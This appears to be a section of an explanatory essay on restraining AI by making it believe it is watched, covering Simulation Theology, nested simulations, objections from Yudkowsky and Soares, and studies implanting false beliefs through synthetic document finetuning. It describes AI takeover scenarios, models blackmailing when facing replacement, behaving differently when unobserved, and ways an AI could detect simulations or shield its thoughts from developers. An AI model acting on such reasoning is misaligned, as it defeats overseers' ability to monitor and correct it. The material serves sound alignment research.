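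Researchers could better test whether a model responds to the mere possibility of being watched by giving it realistic tasks, with no clues about which are tests, and truthfully telling it what share are tests, from 50 percent down to one in a million. If its restraint weakened gradually as the odds fell, and weakened less when the stakes were higher, the model would be weighing a possible watcher roughly as the deterrence argument requires. If it behaved the same at all odds, or changed abruptly at some point, it would probably be following a simpler rule. Even a gradual response would concern only tests run by developers, so researchers would still have to find out whether the model reasons the same way about simulators that no one has told it exist.

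## An AI trained to believe it is watched

Nobody had taught the models in those experiments that someone is always watching them. Developers could try to train this belief into a model. If restraint then became a habit, the AI would hold back without having to reason about simulators.

### Simulation Theology

In *A testable framework for AI alignment* (2026), Josef Habdank of the IT services company DXC Technology proposes a complete worldview for this purpose, called Simulation Theology. It borrows from a method of training robots in which thousands of simulated robots practise walking at once, their pooled experience trains a single network, and engineers then load that network into a real robot. In Simulation Theology, our universe is the simulation and humans are the simulated robots. A "Higher-Level Optimizer" outside the universe uses each human life to improve one network, which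 it will eventually use in its own world.

If an AI killed everyone, the simulation would have nothing left to train, so the optimizer would have no reason to keep running it, and the AI would end with the simulation. Enslaving people would spoil the data, because a coerced person's actions reflect the wishes of whoever controls them. Making everyone live the same comfortable life would produce data too repetitive to be useful. The AI can't take humanity's place, since the optimizer is training a different network. It also can't tell how much harm the optimizer would tolerate, so it should cause none.

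Habdank thinks that belief in an observer is too weak by itself, because the AI would obey only as long as it believed. The theology therefore also gives the AI the purpose of helping humanity flourish and a stake in humanity's survival. Unlike Matolcsi, Habdank offers no reward, because an AI that hoped for one would have a reason to resist being shut down before collecting it. But the stake has a similar drawback, because it depends on the AI wanting to go on existing, and models facing replacement have already resorted to blackmail. Habdank would add a policy of accepting any legitimate shutdown, but this policy would have to overcome the same desire to go on existing.

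The AI doesn't need to be certain that any of this is true. Suppose it thinks the theology has a 2 percent chance of being true and that, if it is true, causing a certain harm has a 10 percent chance of ending the simulation. The risk is then 0.2 percent, so causing the harm is worthwhile only if the AI gains more than 1/500 of what it would lose. This is the deterrence argument again, and it works only on an AI that gives a 0.2 percent risk its proper weight.

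The first version, published in February 2026, was based on the assumption that AIs, like psychopaths, behave well when supervised and deceive people when they aren't. Religious psychopaths were supposed to be an exception, because they believe that a god sees everything and that its punishments are permanent. The evidence for this exception is thin. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life*, a large community survey, found that non-believers scored higher than believers on two psychopathic traits, but only the difference in coldheartedness was large enough to count as even a small effect. Religion may not have caused that difference, since colder people may be less drawn to religion. A difference in average traits also doesn't show how psychopathic believers behave when they are alone.

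The revised version drops the analogy and relies on evidence that models behave better when they think they are being tested. It also cites the economist Robin Hanson, who argued that people who might be living in a simulation should, other things being equal, live more for today and care less about others. Believing only that simulators exist could therefore make an AI more dangerous, which is why the theology also specifies what the simulation is for.

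### An experiment that nobody has run

Nobody has trained Simulation Theology into a model, and Habdank reports no results. The proposed experiment would compare nine versions of one model:

- One learns the full theology.
- Four learn a single part of it: an all-seeing observer who does nothing, a threat of shutdown without an all-seeing observer, a dependence on human welfare without a simulation, or a plain statement that human flourishing matters.
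- One learns the theology's rules of conduct without the theology.
- Three are controls. One gets no further training, one gets ordinary safety training, and one learns an equally elaborate cosmology that has nothing to do with good behaviour.

Researchers would measure how often each version breaks rules covertly, whether it accepts shutdown, and whether its behaviour changes when it seems unobserved. If a simpler version did as well as the full theology, Habdank would prefer the simpler one. The first trials could put each worldview in a model's instructions, though a model can ignore its instructions or act out a worldview without adopting it.

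One criterion for success is that the model's credence in the theology predicts its choices and that researchers can change its behaviour by changing that credence. An AI restrained by habit would fail this test, because it would stay restrained as its credence fell. Yet developers should prefer that AI, since its good behaviour would survive the loss of the belief.

### Simulations inside simulations

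An older proposal is to give an AI repeated experience of being wrong about where it is. Developers train it in a small simulated world, then release it into a larger one that it might take for reality, and repeat this several times. When they release it into the real world, it can't be sure this isn't another simulation. If it sees a chance to seize power, it may hold back in case its real makers are still watching. Dunning K. points out that such an AI would have much better grounds for suspicion than humans do, because it would know it had already lived in at least one simulation.

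Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate probabilities from past cases, shows how strong the suspicion could be. If the last *n* worlds were all simulations, the rule gives a probability of (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2) that the next one is too. After nine simulations, that is 10/11, or about 91 percent.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject the proposal to make an AI think it is in a simulation in *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say they have heard it from senior people at AI companies more often than they would like. Their main objection is that reality looks different from anything developers could build. It is large enough to explain how the AI and its makers came to exist, and it contains far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its laws of physics are simple, unlike the arbitrary rules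 of a video game. If the AI made some brilliant trades on the stock market, a billion human trades might follow within a day, which developers would find very hard to fake.

Evidence like this could quickly outweigh the AI's experience. Suppose the AI starts with odds of 10 to 1 that it is in a simulation, and only one in 10,000 of the developers' simulations would look this realistic. Its odds then fall to 1 to 1,000, a credence of about 0.1 percent.

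Soares has also argued that developers couldn't solve this by tampering with the AI's mind. They might give it a false memory of confirming that it had enormous computing power. The AI could test the memory by using that power to find the prime factors of a huge number, then relying on those factors throughout its later work. If the factors were wrong, the developers would have to hide every resulting error. The plan also requires the AI to know that its makers deceive it, which gives it a reason to protect its mind from them, perhaps by encrypting its thoughts. Soares thinks that anyone who understood an AI well enough to keep up the deception could use that understanding to build one that didn't need deceiving.

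These arguments are convincing for a superintelligence but less so for current models. The *If Anyone Builds It* supplement calls the claim that an AI is being watched a particularly easy lie to spot, yet Claude Mythos 5 mistook the real internet for a simulation. That mistake led to an attack, so confusing an AI about where it is doesn't reliably restrain it.

The strongest reply is that the signs Soares lists can rule out only simulations that today's developers could build. A civilization with far more computing power could simulate a world that has all of those signs. Matolcsi's ten-planet deal and the test in *Alignment by default* both rely on such simulators, and neither requires anyone to deceive an AI today.

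Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might worry a little about powerful simulators, but see no particular reason for it to think that they would want humans spared. It is an equally remote possibility that an alien would be upset if the AI didn't kill humans. They add that Earth's resources would be especially useful at the start of the AI's expansion, so the AI would give up more by sparing humans than Earth's share of the universe suggests. Matolcsi's deal is meant to answer both objections. The supplement points out that neither the objections nor the deal depends on having put the AI through nested simulations.

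Nested simulations might do more to deter an AI that relies on habit. In a simulated world, developers could let the AI seize power and then penalize it every time, which ordinary training can't do. Training would then never reward the AI for distinguishing a real opportunity from a false one, so the AI might learn to hold back from all of them. The simulation would have to be good enough for the lesson to carry over to the real world, and nobody has shown that developers could build such a simulation.

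### Teaching a model something false

Researchers can also change what a model believes through synthetic document finetuning, which means further training a finished model on thousands of invented documents written as if some claim were true. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used this method to teach models that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

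For each claim, the researchers began with a several-paragraph description of a world in which the claim was true. A language model turned this into 40,000 documents, such as news articles, academic papers and textbooks, and revised them. The researchers then trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to predict the text of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without the web pages, Llama tended to bring up the claim in unrelated conversations.

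The trained models repeated the claims and also used them in tasks such as writing code for a smart oven or estimating how much a bakery would spend on maintaining its equipment. Most of the implanted beliefs weakened only slightly when the researchers told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. Most also survived a four-turn debate in which Claude pointed out contradictions. When the researchers put a claim in a model's instructions instead of training the model on it, the model often used the claim but tended to abandon it when challenged.

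The results depended on how plausible the claim was. Slocum and colleagues also trained probes on a smaller model's internal activity to see whether models represented false claims differently from true ones.

| Type of false claim | Example | Did the belief survive challenges? | Could a probe tell it from a true one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Usually | No |
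| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | Usually | In two of five cases |
| Technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Usually | Yes |
| Obvious error | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance | Often not | Yes |

A probe's success doesn't prove that the model disbelieved a claim, because the invented documents contained more expressions of surprise than ordinary web pages, and the probe may have detected traces of this surprise.

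The model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to find the errors in a passage that stated it. An AI trained to believe in simulators might likewise behave as if watched during ordinary work, then reject that belief when it examined its own assumptions before a takeover.

No measurement contradicts the claim that simulators are watching, so it may be easier to implant than a false law of gravity. But Slocum and colleagues tested isolated facts, and they warn that many safety applications may require connected systems of belief, or beliefs about what is right. Simulation Theology would require a model to adopt both kinds of belief.

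They also tested whether longer reasoning would undo the training. They gave six false beliefs to Qwen3-32B, a model designed to reason before it answers, and tried four ways of making it reason more. None consistently weakened the beliefs. Once the model had settled on an answer early in its reasoning, it rarely changed it. The researchers suspect that current training doesn't reward models for questioning what they firmly believe. However, the tests stopped at about 1,200 tokens, or roughly two pages of text, because after that the model only repeated itself. An AI planning a takeover could reflect for far longer.

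Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to train one model to believe any claim placed in a marked part of its instructions. On simple questions about new claims, the original Qwen3-8B model acted on the claim without citing its instructions 9 percent of the time. After training on documents about 10,000 other claims, it did so 86 percent of the time. But the model abandoned these beliefs under challenge more often than models trained on a single claim did, and the most obviously false claims were hard to implant.

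Sutradhar and Roger also tried claims about the model's own situation, which are closer to telling an AI that it is being watched. Using scenarios from Anthropic's blackmail study, they tried to change whether small models thought they were being tested. In these early trials, their method was not clearly better than putting the same words in ordinary instructions. They don't claim that the models believed what they read, because a model that only went along with a claim would behave the same way. The evidence that models can deeply believe implanted facts about cakes and golfers therefore doesn't yet extend to facts about who is watching them.

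### If the AI stops believing

An agent that decides by calculating expected value treats a trained-in belief that it is watched as one more probability. Arguments can raise or lower that probability, and the agent stops holding back once it is too low to make restraint worthwhile. An agent that acts from habit might ignore Matolcsi's offer and still refuse to harm people, because it was trained to refuse. It might therefore keep refusing even after someone proved that nobody was watching.

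Reflection could remove an AI's belief that it is watched more easily than its habit of behaving well. Accurate beliefs are useful for almost any goal, so a reflective AI has reason to look for false ones, and it can read published research on how developers implant them. A false belief also conflicts with many true ones, so even if developers fixed one conflict, others would probably appear as the AI learned more. But an AI that already cares about people will want to keep caring about them after it stops believing in simulators, much as many people who lose their religious faith still don't steal.

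If the AI held back only to avoid punishment, it would stop holding back once it no longer believed it was watched. Until then, it would behave exactly like an AI that had come to care about people. Developers could try to tell the two apart by training a model to believe it is always watched, then training the belief away and checking whether it still held back. The test would be informative only if the second round of training removed the belief without also damaging the habit of holding back.

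### The cost of relying on a claim that developers think is false

Habdank recognises that Simulation Theology could become a noble lie, and says developers must publish it and present it to the AI as an invented worldview whose central premise may or may not be true. The AI must also describe it honestly to anyone who asks. Habdank suggests synthetic document finetuning as one way to teach the theology, but the documents used in this method normally present a claim as established fact, which makes these conditions hard to meet. Documents that called the premise a hypothesis would be honest, but nobody knows whether they would produce an equally firm belief.

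An AI that catches its developers lying to it might never believe them again, according to an answer in *Matrioshka Testing*, a discussion of nested simulations on a question-and-answer site. It would then have less reason to believe their honest promises, including a promise to give it planets if it spares humans.

Implanting a false belief can also affect a model's judgment on other subjects. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether various things were real or fictional, including Hogwarts and an invented river. Models trained to believe a single false claim became worse at telling the difference, whereas the model trained on many claims kept most of this ability. Losing it would be especially dangerous in an AI that already suspects its world is simulated, because the AI might decide that the people it could harm aren't real.

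The belief could also interfere with safety testing. Researchers sometimes want to see how a model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, which they couldn't do with a model that believed it was always watched. People could also exploit the belief by forging messages from the optimizer. Habdank would therefore teach the AI that nobody can speak for the optimizer, and test it with forged messages.

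The version of the model that learns only the theology's rules would avoid most of these problems. If it behaved as well as the version that learns the whole theology, developers could tell an AI not to harm people without inventing anyone to watch it.
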